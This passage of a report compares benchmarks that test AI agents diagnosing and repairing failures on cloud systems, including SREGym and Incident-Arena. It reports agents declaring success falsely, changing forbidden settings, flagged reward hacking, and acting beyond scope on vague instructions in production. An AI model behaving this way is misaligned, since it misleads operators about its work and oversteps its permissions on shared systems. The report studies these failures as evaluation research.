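The format probably makes guessing easier, because the agent receives a list of the allowed components and fault types. An error message that would leave an operator with many possibilities may match only one item on the list.

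An ungrounded diagnosis can still be useful, but someone has to complete it. In one case, a login service was trying to reach its database on port 34001. The agent confirmed that the connection failed and correctly reported an invalid port, but it never found that the database used port 3306. An operator would still have had to look that up before repairing the service.

Coding agents also succeed by luck. AgentLens, an analysis of coding agents cited in *DataTrace*, found that between 0.5% and 23.2% of patches that passed their tests came from chaotic or unverified work, depending on the model. The two studies define luck differently, so their percentages can't be compared. Unlike a lucky patch, which has at least passed its tests, a lucky diagnosis has no equivalent check until someone acts on it, so ungrounded answers are likely to limit delegation more in operations than in coding.

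### Where the investigations go wrong

Accuracy on Cloud-OpsBench depended heavily on the type of fault. On TrainTicket, GPT-5 solved 88% of the easy cases, 89% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which are performance faults such as network delays. In these faults, every container can look healthy while slowness spreads from one service to the next. Qwen3.5-Plus did best of the 11 models on the hard cases, solving 29%.

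Agents often blamed the component with the most noticeable symptoms. When a shared database failed, for example, they sometimes named the service that logged the errors. They also overlooked missing data, although a lack of logs from a component may mean that it has stopped. Some tested a connection on the wrong port and treated the failed test as part of the incident. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) looks for such errors on a larger scale, covering 48,000 simulated failure scenarios using six models on OpenRCA and another dataset. It identifies 16 common reasoning failures.

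Some of the weakness comes from the harness. Wang and colleagues ran one model, GLM-5.1, in a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls and then in Codex, OpenAI's harness for coding. Switching to Codex raised the model's accuracy on TrainTicket from 55% to 67% and its evidence closure from 38% to 81%. Codex took more steps than the simple loop and used about 60% more text per case. OpenCode, another coding harness, took even more steps but scored lower than Codex on both measures.

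This helps to explain the turn counts on ITBench-AA. Models that take more turns are not generally more accurate, because a long investigation may mean that the model is lost. But the same model can do better with a longer investigation if the harness organises it well. A harness made for coding also greatly improved diagnosis, so at least part of the progress in coding agents carries over to operations. That would tend to shorten any lag between automating coding and automating operations.

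Instructions can also affect performance, sometimes for the worse. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* reports that, on OpenRCA, removing a five-step procedure increased the number of fully solved cases in all three conditions, including a doubling from 11 to 22 in one. None of the differences remained statistically significant after correction, so the result is only suggestive.

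### Incidents that are not incidents

Every case in ITBench-AA, OpenRCA and Cloud-OpsBench contains a fault, so an agent never has to decide whether anything is wrong. ITBench-AA's formula could not score a case without a fault, because there would be no true cause to find. But operators also receive false alarms, and an agent that always names a cause could lead someone to try to repair a healthy system.

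ORCA-bench has 884 incident tasks and 195 controls with no fault, all using recorded telemetry, according to *Incident-Arena*, a benchmark of live repairs (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026). An agent that always named a cause would be wrong on all the controls, which make up 18% of the tasks.

Fu and colleagues also report that the weakest model on ORCA-bench invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports. A fluent incident report is therefore poor evidence of a real incident, at least when it comes from a weak model. The figure covers all of that model's reports, not just those on the controls, so it doesn't measure how often a leading model would raise a false alarm.

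### What a snapshot leaves out

A snapshot gives every agent the same incident. On a live cluster, a tester has to set up a clean system, start the traffic, inject the fault, check that it took effect and restore everything afterwards. Even then, the next agent may face a milder or more severe version of the failure. A Cloud-OpsBench case takes up less than 9 MB on average, even for the larger application, and researchers can replay it as often as needed. Snapshots made it possible to compare GLM-5.1 in different harnesses on identical evidence.

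But the agent can see only what was recorded. In Cloud-OpsBench, a request for anything else returns an error or an empty result. Wang and colleagues also exclude failures that can only be understood from a longer history or from the system's later behavior. Each of their cases has one fault, while real incidents may have several that interact.

An agent also cannot test a hypothesis by changing the system, a step in Google's troubleshooting method. In GitHub's Actions outage of 6 August, an agent with only a snapshot could have suspected the new version but could not have rolled it back to rule it out. It would have had to identify the cause from existing records, which may not contain the answer.

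Agents in ITBench-AA work from recorded evidence rather than on a live system, so a mistake harms nobody, much as in a coding task. Low scores must therefore come from the difficulty of the diagnosis or from the way the benchmark grades it, not from the danger of working on a production system.

High scores would not show that an agent can repair a failure. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a study in which agents gave an invalid recovery action for between 39.5% and 62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents.

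## SREGym: diagnosing and repairing faults in a running system

In SREGym, an agent must diagnose and then repair a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster. The agent can test a hypothesis by changing the system and watching what happens, which is impossible with the recorded evidence in ITBench-AA. Clark and colleagues released the benchmark in May 2026. It has 90 problems, 34 taken directly from two older benchmarks, ITBench and AIOpsLab.

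### AIOpsLab and its separate tasks

Microsoft Research published AIOpsLab in January 2025, a month before ITBench. *AIOpsLab* (Chen, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) points to SWE-bench as the counterpart for coding. SWE-bench dates from October 2023, so coding agents had a shared test of realistic work about 15 months earlier. Microsoft's post introducing AIOpsLab says that existing approaches to operations agents lacked standard metrics and a common way to classify tasks. This later start may explain part of any lag in operations behind coding.

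AIOpsLab runs an application made of microservices, which are small programs that call one another over a network. It sends the application simulated traffic, injects a fault and gives the agent telemetry. According to *RIVA* (2026), a paper on detecting configuration errors that uses AIOpsLab for its experiments, the tasks are detecting an incident, locating it, diagnosing its root cause and repairing it. Each task is a separate problem, so an agent can do well on all of them without handling a single incident from start to finish.

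In SREGym, the agent submits a diagnosis and then tries to repair the same failure. Clark and colleagues count the attempts in which it gets both right, which they call end-to-end success. The agent isn't told whether its diagnosis was correct, so, like an operator, it has to work that out from how the system responds.

### How a problem works

Each problem combines an environment, an interface for the agent, a set of faults and noise, and the verifiers that grade the result.

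The environment is a cluster with three worker machines and up to 139 pods that can receive a fault. A pod is a container, or a small group of containers, that Kubernetes starts and stops together. The largest application, Train Ticket, has about 40 microservices, while companies such as Netflix and Uber run thousands. An agent in SREGym therefore has far fewer possible sources of a fault to consider than an operator at a large company.

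Agents in SREGym work mostly through kubectl, the standard command-line tool for Kubernetes, and have to call a function to submit their answers. SREGym can run Claude Code and Codex unmodified, whereas AIOpsLab passes every action through its own loop of reasoning and tool use, so researchers have to adapt agents with other designs before testing them. Agents in SREGym have a 30-minute limit.

SREGym's faults are defects that an agent can correct. Chaos Mesh and similar tools produce only symptoms, such as dropped network packets, which an agent can stop only by switching off the tool. SREGym also hides its fault injector from the agent, while in AIOpsLab and ITBench the injector runs in a pod that the agent can find and disable.

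Faults occur at several levels of the system. At the application level, a program may lack a setting that it needs to start, or a database may have the wrong password. At the Kubernetes level, a service may have the wrong port or too little memory. SREGym imitates faults in the operating system and hardware by making programs' requests to the operating system fail. For example, a program may be unable to read a file, as if the disk were damaged.

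Noise consists of disturbances unrelated to the fault, such as a pod that crashes briefly or a temporary shortage of resources. When noise is on, SREGym starts two random disturbances every five minutes, and each lasts two minutes. Real systems also have slow declines and irregular surges in traffic, which SREGym doesn't yet simulate.

Clark and colleagues count 3,623 workable pairs of a fault and a place to inject it, and the 90 problems use 2.5% of them. They also present SREGym as a training environment and plan to adapt it for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If agents are worse at operations partly because they have had few systems to practise on, this training could shorten the lag behind coding.

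### A failure that outlasts its cause

Some SREGym problems are metastable failures, in which a disturbance pushes a system into a bad state that continues after the disturbance ends. In one example, clients send a service 3,000 requests a second, give up on any attempt that takes longer than 50 milliseconds, and retry up to 30 times. This works until the service briefly runs short of processor time and answers too late. The clients then send their requests again while the service is still working on the attempts they abandoned.

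Each request can now produce 31 attempts, so the load can reach

3,000 × (1 + 30) = 93,000 attempts per second.

Suppose the healthy service can handle 5,000 attempts a second, which is plenty for 3,000 requests. It would then clear a queue of 250 attempts in 50 milliseconds. If the queue is longer than that when the processor shortage ends, every new attempt will time out before the service reaches it. The service is back at full speed, but its answers arrive too late, so the clients keep retrying. Up to 93,000 attempts arrive each second and only 5,000 leave, so the queue can't shrink. Ending the shortage therefore doesn't repair the failure, and someone has to stop the retries and clear the queue, for instance by restarting the service.

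SREGym builds these problems by combining a fault in the application, such as a bad retry policy, with a limit on processor time or memory. The limit causes no error messages, and an agent can find it only by inspecting the deployment's configuration. The symptoms continue if the agent corrects only the application fault. To fix the problem fully, the agent must also remove the limit and restart the application.

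Agents reliably found the application fault, but none identified how it interacted with the limit. In one run, Codex found the limit and then dismissed the application fault as a side effect. Some agents still ended the failure by correcting the application's configuration and restarting the affected services, but if they left the limit in place, the system would have remained vulnerable to another disturbance.

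In other attempts, the agent's diagnosis was further from the real fault. In one problem, a bad setting made programs spend too much time freeing unused memory. The agent never looked at this setting. It saw a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services, decided that a network rule was slowing the traffic, and proposed repairs to that rule, which did not exist.

### Nine questions about a diagnosis

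Agents write their diagnoses in ordinary language, so a program can't simply compare them with a stored answer. Clark and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge. It compares each diagnosis with a record of the injected fault and answers nine yes-or-no questions, three in each of three dimensions:

| Dimension | What the judge checks |
|---|---|
| Location | The diagnosis names the component where the fault began; it distinguishes this from components that failed as a result; it does not name a healthy component as the origin |
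| Mechanism | It identifies the kind of fault; it gives specifics, such as the wrong port number; it does not suggest an unrelated kind of fault |
| Scope | It does not blame uninvolved components; it includes every component involved; it describes the symptoms correctly |

The dimensions have equal weight. If L, M and S are the numbers of "yes" answers in each, then

score = (1/3)(L/3) + (1/3)(M/3) + (1/3)(S/3) = (L + M + S) / 9.

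A diagnosis passes with a score of at least 7/9, so it can fail two questions but not three. An agent that gets the location and scope entirely right but the mechanism entirely wrong scores 6/9 and fails. An agent that finds the right fault but omits the port number and blames one component that isn't at fault can still score 7/9 and pass. ITBench-AA would halve its score for wrongly blaming that component.

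The questions overlap, so an agent can lose several points for one mistake. An agent that identifies the wrong service as faulty will usually fail all three questions on location and at least one on scope.

The judge's decisions agreed closely with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.90. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

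A kappa of 0.90 would mean that the judge and the expert agreed on 95% of cases if each passed half of the diagnoses, since they would then agree half the time by chance. Sonnet 4.6 also powers two of the four agents in the study, so it might still give higher marks to answers written in its own style. Specific questions leave less room for this bias than a single overall mark would.

### Checking a repair

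SREGym checks a repair by probing the running system, whereas ITBench checks whether an alert has cleared. In eight of 18 ITBench repair problems, a program that just keeps restarting pods can clear the alert without correcting the defect, so it would score 44% on the 18 problems.

For metastable failures, SREGym's verifier keeps monitoring the system, because the system may recover briefly and then relapse. Incident-Arena, a later benchmark, checks more strictly whether a repair lasts and does no damage.

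### What agents scored

Clark and colleagues tested four combinations of agent and model, with three attempts at each problem both with and without noise. Stratus is designed for SRE, while Claude Code and Codex are general coding agents. Each cell gives the pass rate without noise, then with it.

| Agent and model | Diagnosis | Repair | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.6% / 62.6% | 75.6% / 76.3% | 60.7% / 53.7% |
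| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5% / 51.5% | 78.5% / 61.1% | 54.8% / 39.6% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 70.0% / 59.3% | 63.7% / 61.9% | 53.3% / 45.9% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% / 38.1% | 40.4% / 41.9% | 27.4% / 26.7% |

Diagnosis rates range from 38.1% to 72.6%, and repair rates from 40.4% to 78.5%. The lowest rates have changed since the first release. In a version from May, Clark and colleagues reported them as 38.9% for diagnosis and 57.3% for repair. The results are also dated, because the GPT-5.4 version tested is from March 2026 and newer models have made large gains on Terminal-Bench.

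SREGym has a public leaderboard open to other agents, and companies have begun to report SREGym results when they launch products. Clark and colleagues give two examples from October 2026: Devin Oncall, an agent that responds to alerts first and calls a human when needed, and Scout 1.0, a model for SRE from the monitoring company Datadog.

A correct diagnosis made a successful repair much more likely, but agents could often manage without one. They repaired 68–89% of failures that they had diagnosed correctly and 22–62% of those that they had not. For Stratus with Sonnet 4.6, without noise, the two parts add up as follows:

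repair rate = (0.615 × 0.892) + (0.385 × 0.615) ≈ 0.549 + 0.237 ≈ 0.785.

About 30% of its successful repairs therefore came after a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 20% for Claude Code. Sometimes the agent recognised a symptom and applied a standard remedy without knowing the cause. In other cases it noticed that the failure had persisted, reconsidered and tried again. Stratus averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

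This is an advantage of working on a live system, but someone may still have to find the cause afterwards to prevent the failure from recurring. Codex also failed to repair about a quarter of the failures it had diagnosed correctly.

### Noise and the first plausible suspect

Noise lowered diagnosis rates by about ten percentage points for the three stronger combinations and by two points for Stratus with Kimi K2.5. Repair rates barely changed, except that the rate for Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 fell by 17 points. Stratus often ran out of time in the noisy condition, and after a wrong diagnosis it made only 1.6 repair attempts on average.

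Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, which was sometimes noise. They could make the same mistake even when there was no noise. In one problem, the frontend of an online shop lacked a setting it needed. Neither Stratus nor Claude Code inspected the frontend in any run. Stratus blamed another component's low memory limit, and Claude Code blamed the software that collects traces.

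Agents also stuck with a first guess when the evidence pointed to a different cause. In one problem, a database had the wrong password, so a service that relied on it kept crashing. The agents could see that the service reached the database over the network but then failed to connect properly, which suggests a login problem. In one run, the agent repeatedly mentioned the command that sets the password as a possible cause, but it still blamed a lack of memory.

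Clark and colleagues contrast this with a human engineer, who could pursue several hypotheses at once. But they report no human scores on the same problems, and people also fixate on early hypotheses, so it's unclear how large the difference is.

### Familiar failures and new ones

SREGym takes 34 problems from older benchmarks and adds 43 with similar faults and 13 with failures that the older benchmarks lack, such as bad disks and metastable failures. The table gives end-to-end success without noise.

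| Agent and model | From older benchmarks | New, similar faults | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 32.6% | 10.3% |

The agents did about as well on new problems with familiar faults as on older problems, so they probably weren't relying on memorised solutions. Their success rates fell sharply on new kinds of failure. According to the abstract, results differ by up to 40% between kinds of failure, but Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 scored 46 percentage points lower on the new kinds of failure than on the older problems.

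The rates for new kinds of failure are uncertain, because 13 problems with three attempts each give only 39 results per agent. Claude Code's end-to-end success rate on these problems was 28.2% (11 successes) without noise and 48.7% (19 successes) with it. Noise is unlikely to have helped, so much of that difference may be due to chance.

The disk problem shows more clearly what the agents missed. A damaged disk makes some file reads fail, and the databases on that machine crash with an input/output error. In nine runs without noise, three each for Stratus, Claude Code and Codex, no diagnosis scored above 0.22 (two of nine questions), and none answered any of the questions on mechanism correctly. The agents blamed dropped connections, heavy traffic or an application that handled errors badly. They never suggested checking the disk, which is a standard response to such an error.

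These harder problems may resemble serious outages more than the familiar ones do. GitHub's Actions outage of 6 August, for example, had a combination of causes, as the metastable failures do. An agent that handles single faults well could take over many routine incidents but still be of little help in an outage like GitHub's.

### A specialised agent against coding agents

Stratus divides the work between several agents, including one for diagnosis and one for repair. *STRATUS*, the paper that introduced it, sets a safety rule, called Transactional No-Regression, that an attempted repair shouldn't leave the system worse off. Stratus can undo a failed attempt before trying again. On AIOpsLab and ITBench, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier SRE agents.

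Stratus and Claude Code both ran Sonnet 4.6 on SREGym, so comparing them holds the model constant. Claude Code's diagnosis rate was 11 points higher with and without noise. On repair, Stratus was three points ahead without noise, but Claude Code was 15 points ahead with noise. Several of SREGym's developers also built Stratus, so the result is unlikely to reflect a bias towards the coding agent.

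An agent made for coding therefore did at least as well overall as one made for operations. This is consistent with Cloud-OpsBench, where a coding harness improved diagnosis, and further supports the view that progress in coding carries over to operations. But the evidence is limited, and Clark and colleagues call their conclusions on this point tentative because they tested so few combinations.

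Without noise, Stratus submitted a diagnosis after an average of 114 seconds, while Claude Code took 293 seconds and processed 1.8 times as much text over the whole problem. Stratus has its own tools for querying metrics and traces, and it filters the data before passing it to the model. It could be the better choice for a company that handles many routine alerts and has to watch its costs.

Stratus's most common change was to edit the configuration, while Claude Code and Codex most often restarted part of the application. A restart can clear a fault quickly but may interrupt users. Agents get no extra credit in SREGym's pass rates for being able to undo their mistakes, although an operator might value that more than a slightly higher pass rate.

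Clark and colleagues argue that SRE needs different abilities from coding. Their results on familiar faults give this little support, because Claude Code did well there without tools made for operations. The bad disk and the metastable failures are better evidence, because an agent has to understand how hardware, the cluster and the application affect one another. But Stratus failed to diagnose those problems too, so its specialised design didn't give it the ability it needed.

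## Incident-Arena: whether a repair lasts and does no damage

An operator can restore a service and still leave it worse off, for example with a repair that disappears at the next restart. Incident-Arena, which Fu and colleagues released in October 2026, checks for such failures more strictly than SREGym does. The agent has an hour to repair a live application. To pass, it must restore the service with a repair that lasts and do no damage in the process.

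### The applications and what the agent may change

People wrote the 20 tasks by hand. Thirteen use slack-spine, a team messaging system that runs in 35 pods. Six use Frappe, the software that the business package ERPNext is built on, and one uses Saleor, a platform for online shops.

Each attempt uses a new one-machine Kubernetes cluster, where a load generator sends traffic to the application throughout. The fault may be in the configuration, the live state of a running program, or the packaged program itself. Twelve tasks combine two or three faults, and in 15 the symptoms appear only under load.

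The agent works in its own container and can read the application's metrics and logs. It can make changes only through the interfaces the task provides, such as a database's administrative interface. Each task permits changes only to certain settings, sometimes only within a range. An agent that raises a connection limit too far, or alters a protected database setting, fails even if the service recovers.

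### Two gates

When the agent declares it has finished, the verifier applies two gates. The first requires the service's health measurements to return to their normal bounds while traffic continues. The second requires the repair to survive a restart, or the next occurrence of whatever triggered the failure. It also requires the agent to have stayed within its permissions and preserved the data.

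Fu and colleagues checked that a scripted version of the reference repair passes all 20 tasks and that an agent that does nothing fails them all. Each task is therefore solvable, and none resolves itself. ITBench's repair checks were looser, and a program that just kept restarting pods could pass some of them.

Of the 3,000 attempts, 1,139 passed both gates, 625 failed both and 1,236 passed only one. A verifier with only one gate would have accepted 71% or 46% of attempts, depending on the gate, instead of 38%. It isn't clear which gate is stricter, because the table of verdicts has only 246 attempts that failed on recovery alone, while the analysis of failures counts at least 340.

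Fu and colleagues also tested whether an agent could pass by wrongly reporting success. They altered one Frappe task so that an outside process put the database fault back about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts the agent reported that it had resolved the fault, and the verifier rejected all 11. Each of those agents had made a real test write to the database, which happened to succeed in the second before the fault returned. An operator who relied on one successful test would have made the same mistake.

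### A task with two faults

In one Frappe task, users can't save anything and background jobs pile up. MariaDB, the database, is in read-only mode, so every write fails. Separately, Redis, which holds the queue of background jobs, has a bad setting that makes it run out of memory.

The agent has to notice two problems, since fixing the database does not fix the queue. It then has to make the database writable and correct the queue's setting. Both programs accept new settings while running but lose them at the next restart unless someone also saves them in the configuration. An agent could therefore make both changes, see the application working, declare success and still fail the second gate.

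Agents issued every action of the reference repair in 108 of 150 attempts at this task, but only 23 attempts passed, so at least 85 failed even though the agent had issued the full repair. Of the 127 failed attempts, 88 failed both gates and 39 failed one.

The results for individual models on single tasks are unreliable. In one table, GPT-6 Astra passes this task in 13 of 15 attempts, but in another it fails all three attempts at one reasoning setting, which would leave at most 12 passes. The totals for each task and each model are consistent, so the rest of the discussion relies mainly on them.

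### Scores and costs

Fu and colleagues tested ten model-harness pairs, with three attempts per task at each reasoning setting (how much the model deliberates before it acts). The table averages over those settings. The last column is the average cost of an attempt divided by the pass rate, which gives the cost per success, including failed attempts.

| Model and harness | Pass rate | Cost per attempt | Cost per success |
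|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 59.0% | $3.28 | $5.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 54.0% | $2.00 | $3.70 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 44.0% | $3.99 | $9.07 |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 39.3% | $0.81 | $2.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 37.3% | $2.51 | $6.73 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 35.7% | $2.30 | $6.44 |
| GLM-5.3, Claude Code | 30.7% | $1.97 | $6.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, Codex | 28.0% | $1.14 | $4.07 |
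| Grok 4.7, Grok Build | 26.3% | $6.27 | $23.84 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Muse Code | 25.6% | $1.49 | $5.82 |

The best single configuration was GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest reasoning setting, but its exact score is uncertain. The abstract gives 64.3% as the highest score for frontier models, the conclusion gives 65% for Astra, and a count of passing attempts by task gives 36 out of 60, or 60%.

These costs are tiny compared with the cost of an engineer's time or an hour of downtime. GPT-6 Sol is the cheapest per success, but a company would probably care more about the six attempts in ten that fail, because a failed attempt may leave the service down or its data damaged.

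Fu and colleagues report that Astra passed three times in a row 41% of the time, because it nearly always passed some tasks and never passed others. If it had a 59% chance on every task, the rate would be about 21% (0.59³). This pattern would help a company decide which incidents to delegate if it could tell in advance which ones Astra would nearly always pass.

More reasoning raised the pass rate only slightly, if at all. Eight of the models have the same five reasoning settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, their combined pass rate rose from 39.2% to 43.8%, while their average cost rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from -4.8 to +13.8 points, so there may be no effect. The pass rate rose 9.7 points on tasks with several faults and fell 3.1 points on tasks with one. More reasoning may help an agent find a second fault, but the data are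 too noisy to establish this.

The benchmark can't reliably rank the leaders either, since Astra's interval (43% to 74%) largely overlaps that of Opus 5.5 (39% to 69%). Each setting gets only three attempts, but the small number of tasks matters more. Thirteen of the 20 tasks use the same application, and several of those are close variants, such as three in which messages fail after a strict consistency mode turns on. Fu and colleagues build such environments themselves, so they have some interest in finding that agents still need them. The results compare agents only with other agents, so evidence on how people do at comparable work has to come from other benchmarks.

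Fu and colleagues had four models judge the attempts for reward hacking. Of the 2,272 attempts that all four judged, the models flagged 15.0% to 68.3% as at least suspicious, depending on the judge, and 0% to 3.2% as using a strategy aimed at passing the checks.

### Issuing a repair and restoring the service

The reference repair for each task is a short set of actions, so Fu and colleagues could check whether an agent had issued all of them. Of 2,967 attempts with a usable record, 1,638 (55%) had. Only 966 of those passed. Among the other 1,329 attempts, 73 passed by some other route. The overall pass rate was therefore

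(966 + 73) / 2,967 ≈ 35%.

If every attempt with a complete repair had passed, it would have been

(1,638 + 73) / 2,967 ≈ 58%.

The difference of about 23 percentage points is the part of the work that comes after the right actions: seeing the system through to recovery and not spoiling the repair. (The 35% is lower than the 38% in the main results. The analysis of failures counts 1,948 of them, while the main results imply 1,861, and Fu and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

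Coding benchmarks have no close equivalent to these 23 points. A correct patch passes when the tests run. The agent could still spoil the patch with a later edit, but it doesn't have to repair damage the bug has already done or wait for the code to recover.

Most failures came from not finding all of the repair. In 1,256 of the 1,928 failures in this calculation (65%), the agent never had the complete repair in place, and in 457 attempts it never issued any of the reference actions. This seems to contradict Fu and colleagues' conclusion that agents are held back mainly by not knowing when to stop.

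The conclusion fits the stronger models better. Opus 5.5 issued the complete repair in 73.6% of its attempts, but 46% of all its attempts failed. Attempts without a complete repair can account for at most 26.4 of those 46 points, so at least two in five of its failures came after a complete repair. As models get better at finding the repair, failures of this kind will probably make up a larger share of the total.

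Agents usually began well, taking their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes, but in tasks with several faults they often stopped after correcting one. In 595 attempts at those tasks, the agent carried out part of the reference repair. Only 15 of these 595 attempts passed, though the agent declared the job complete in 549. One fault can hide another, and an agent that sees the measurements improve after its first change may conclude that it has found the whole problem.

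### How complete repairs still failed

Of the 672 attempts that failed despite a complete repair, 340 failed only because the service had not recovered. Sometimes the agent had stopped too soon, while a queue was still draining or a program was still restarting. More often, the fault had left behind problems such as a backlog or duplicated records, which kept the measurements out of bounds until someone cleared them. Most of these systems never recovered during the graded period, so waiting would not have been enough. The agent needed to check the service again and clear the remaining damage, as GitHub's engineers did with the backlog in the August database outage.

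Another 329 attempts failed a check in the second gate, mostly because the agent undid its own success. In 145, it moved a recurring maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it corrected the size of a connection pool (the set of database connections that a program keeps open) and then raised it past the permitted maximum.

Agents that left a complete repair alone passed 69.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for those that made further changes. Agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 18.6% for those that took ten minutes or more. A long delay is partly a sign that the attempt was already in trouble, because an agent that can see the service is still unhealthy will keep working. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict the finding that agents stop too early. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern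 within single tasks, so it isn't explained by hard tasks taking longer. But some attempts at the same task may still go worse than others, so the pattern doesn't show that agents would do better by declaring success sooner.

The next table covers all 1,948 failures, including those without a complete repair. The first column of numbers counts each failure once, under a single class. Some of its totals are calculated from the shares that Fu and colleagues give for each model. The second column counts a failure under every description it meets, so one failure can appear several times.

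| What went wrong | Each failure counted once | All that apply |
|---|---|---|
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | about 517 (27%) | 782 |
| The agent declared success before the service had recovered | 466 (24%) | 756 |
| The agent changed a forbidden setting | about 427 (22%) | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 (16%) | 317 |
| The original fault or its damage remained | 170 (9%) | 809 |
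| Other | about 51 (3%) | not given |

A repair that doesn't survive a restart is especially awkward for an operator because the service looks healthy until a machine reboots weeks later. By then, nobody may connect the failure to the original incident. A benchmark that checks the system only when the agent stops would count such a repair as a success.

Of the 439 failures with a detailed record in which the agent changed a forbidden setting, 261 involved a different part of the system from the one at fault. In another 57, the agent took the right setting past its limit. An unrelated change to a live system can cause another outage. Still, an experienced operator might defend some of the forbidden changes, since the permitted list reflects one author's view of a safe repair.

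The models failed in different ways. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol ran out of time in about 32% and 27% of their failures, while Opus 5.5 more often declared success too early. The test's design may have caused some of the timeouts, because agents had no clock and got only occasional signals about the time. Muse Spark 1.3 also timed out often, which Fu and colleagues blame on its provider.

### From a correct diagnosis to an invalid action

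Agents in Incident-Arena choose a repair and carry it out on the live system. *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?* (Qi, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can choose a repair, without having them carry it out. Its benchmark, R2Act, has 302 recorded incidents from Online Boutique, the smaller of the two applications in Cloud-OpsBench. A model reads the evidence, names the faulty service and the type of fault, and writes a recovery plan. The plan names an operation, such as restarting a service or raising its memory limit, and a target. The evaluator accepts the plan only if it matches one of the valid plans recorded for that incident.

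Five models that had access to similar past incidents named the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of cases. Even when they identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, 39.5% to 62.0% of their plans were invalid. Without the past incidents, 59.1% to 75.3% were invalid. The models wrote each plan in a single step, so these rates don't cover agents that can try a repair and see what happens.

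The models did well on faults that call for common remedies. For processor overload, which calls for more copies of the service, every plan from all five models was valid. The models did worst on faults in DNS, the system that translates a service's name into a network address. Restarting the cart service changes nothing if it can't look up another service, and the valid plan is to repair the name lookup. None of the five models produced a valid plan for any of the 96 DNS incidents.

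Every model scored zero on the DNS incidents, which make up nearly a third of the benchmark, so the marking may be too strict. The best model, GLM, produced valid plans for 60.3% of all incidents, or about 182. None of those were DNS incidents, so it succeeded on about 88% of the remaining 206. Qi and colleagues say that plans for DNS faults often left out the required target, and that across all faults about 30% of invalid plans had a plausible operation but were incomplete or malformed. On a live system, an agent that left out the target would get an error message and could try again.

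Qi and colleagues also ran one model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans that the evaluator had judged valid restored the service, so the evaluator doesn't seem too lenient. But they counted a recovery only if the plan had been judged valid, so the test can't show whether some of the rejected plans would also have worked.

Incident-Arena also tested a fixed rule that chose a repair from the correct service and fault type for every incident, such as "restart" for a failed pod and "add copies" for an overloaded processor. This produced valid plans in 59.9% of cases, almost the same as GLM. The name of a fault therefore doesn't contain enough information to choose a repair. Choosing one also requires knowing which route, limit or dependency to change, and a benchmark can count a diagnosis as correct even if it leaves that out.

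### Agents that exceed their instructions

Incident-Arena defines in advance what the agent may change. In ordinary work, instructions are often vaguer, and the agent has to infer the limits. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle such instructions in 69 routine jobs from DevOps, the combined practice of developing and operating software. The jobs include deleting an old branch of code, restarting a test service and silencing a known alert.

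Each job has 32 versions of the instruction, which vary in how clearly the user states the action, how precisely the user identifies its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test system or a shared production one. The system and the correct action stay the same, so differences in behaviour must come from the wording. The agents ran without asking for approval of each action, and a program compared the system before and after to see what they had changed.

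Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent acted on the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it took a recognised action. The abstract gives this range as a share of all runs, but the agents often took none, and the actual share of all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Both ranges cover instructions from complete to very vague, so neither is a rate for vague instructions alone.

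Vague targets did the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, 67.9% were fully correct when the instruction named a unique object, but only 8.6% were when it used a phrase such as "the old one" that could fit several objects. The agents mostly guessed from context instead of asking which object the user meant.

The agents were barely more careful in riskier settings. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of those on shared or production systems. An operator would usually want much more caution in production.

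How often the agent asked a question depended on both the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 44.5% of its runs in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of its runs in OpenCode. The same OpenAI model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it. If so, better harnesses could reduce the problem without better models. All three models are small or older than the leaders on Incident-Arena, and those leaders may behave differently.

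The benchmark also lets us compare operations with work closer to coding, using the same agents and the same kinds of vagueness. In the seven groups of jobs covering matters such as source code, software builds and releases, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs. The figure was 59.8% for deployment and traffic, and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring. The two operations groups together contain only 15 jobs, so their percentages are rough. Ji and colleagues explain the difference by what the agent has to touch. A branch of code is a single object, so a mistake tends to stay contained, but traffic rules, alerts and quotas are shared, and an edit meant for one service can change the behaviour of others. By this explanation, even an agent equally skilled at both kinds of work would need narrower permissions or closer supervision on the shared systems, and companies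 would have reason to delegate that work later.

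## SRE-Marathon, InfraBench and DBA-Bench: continuous operation, upkeep and a human baseline

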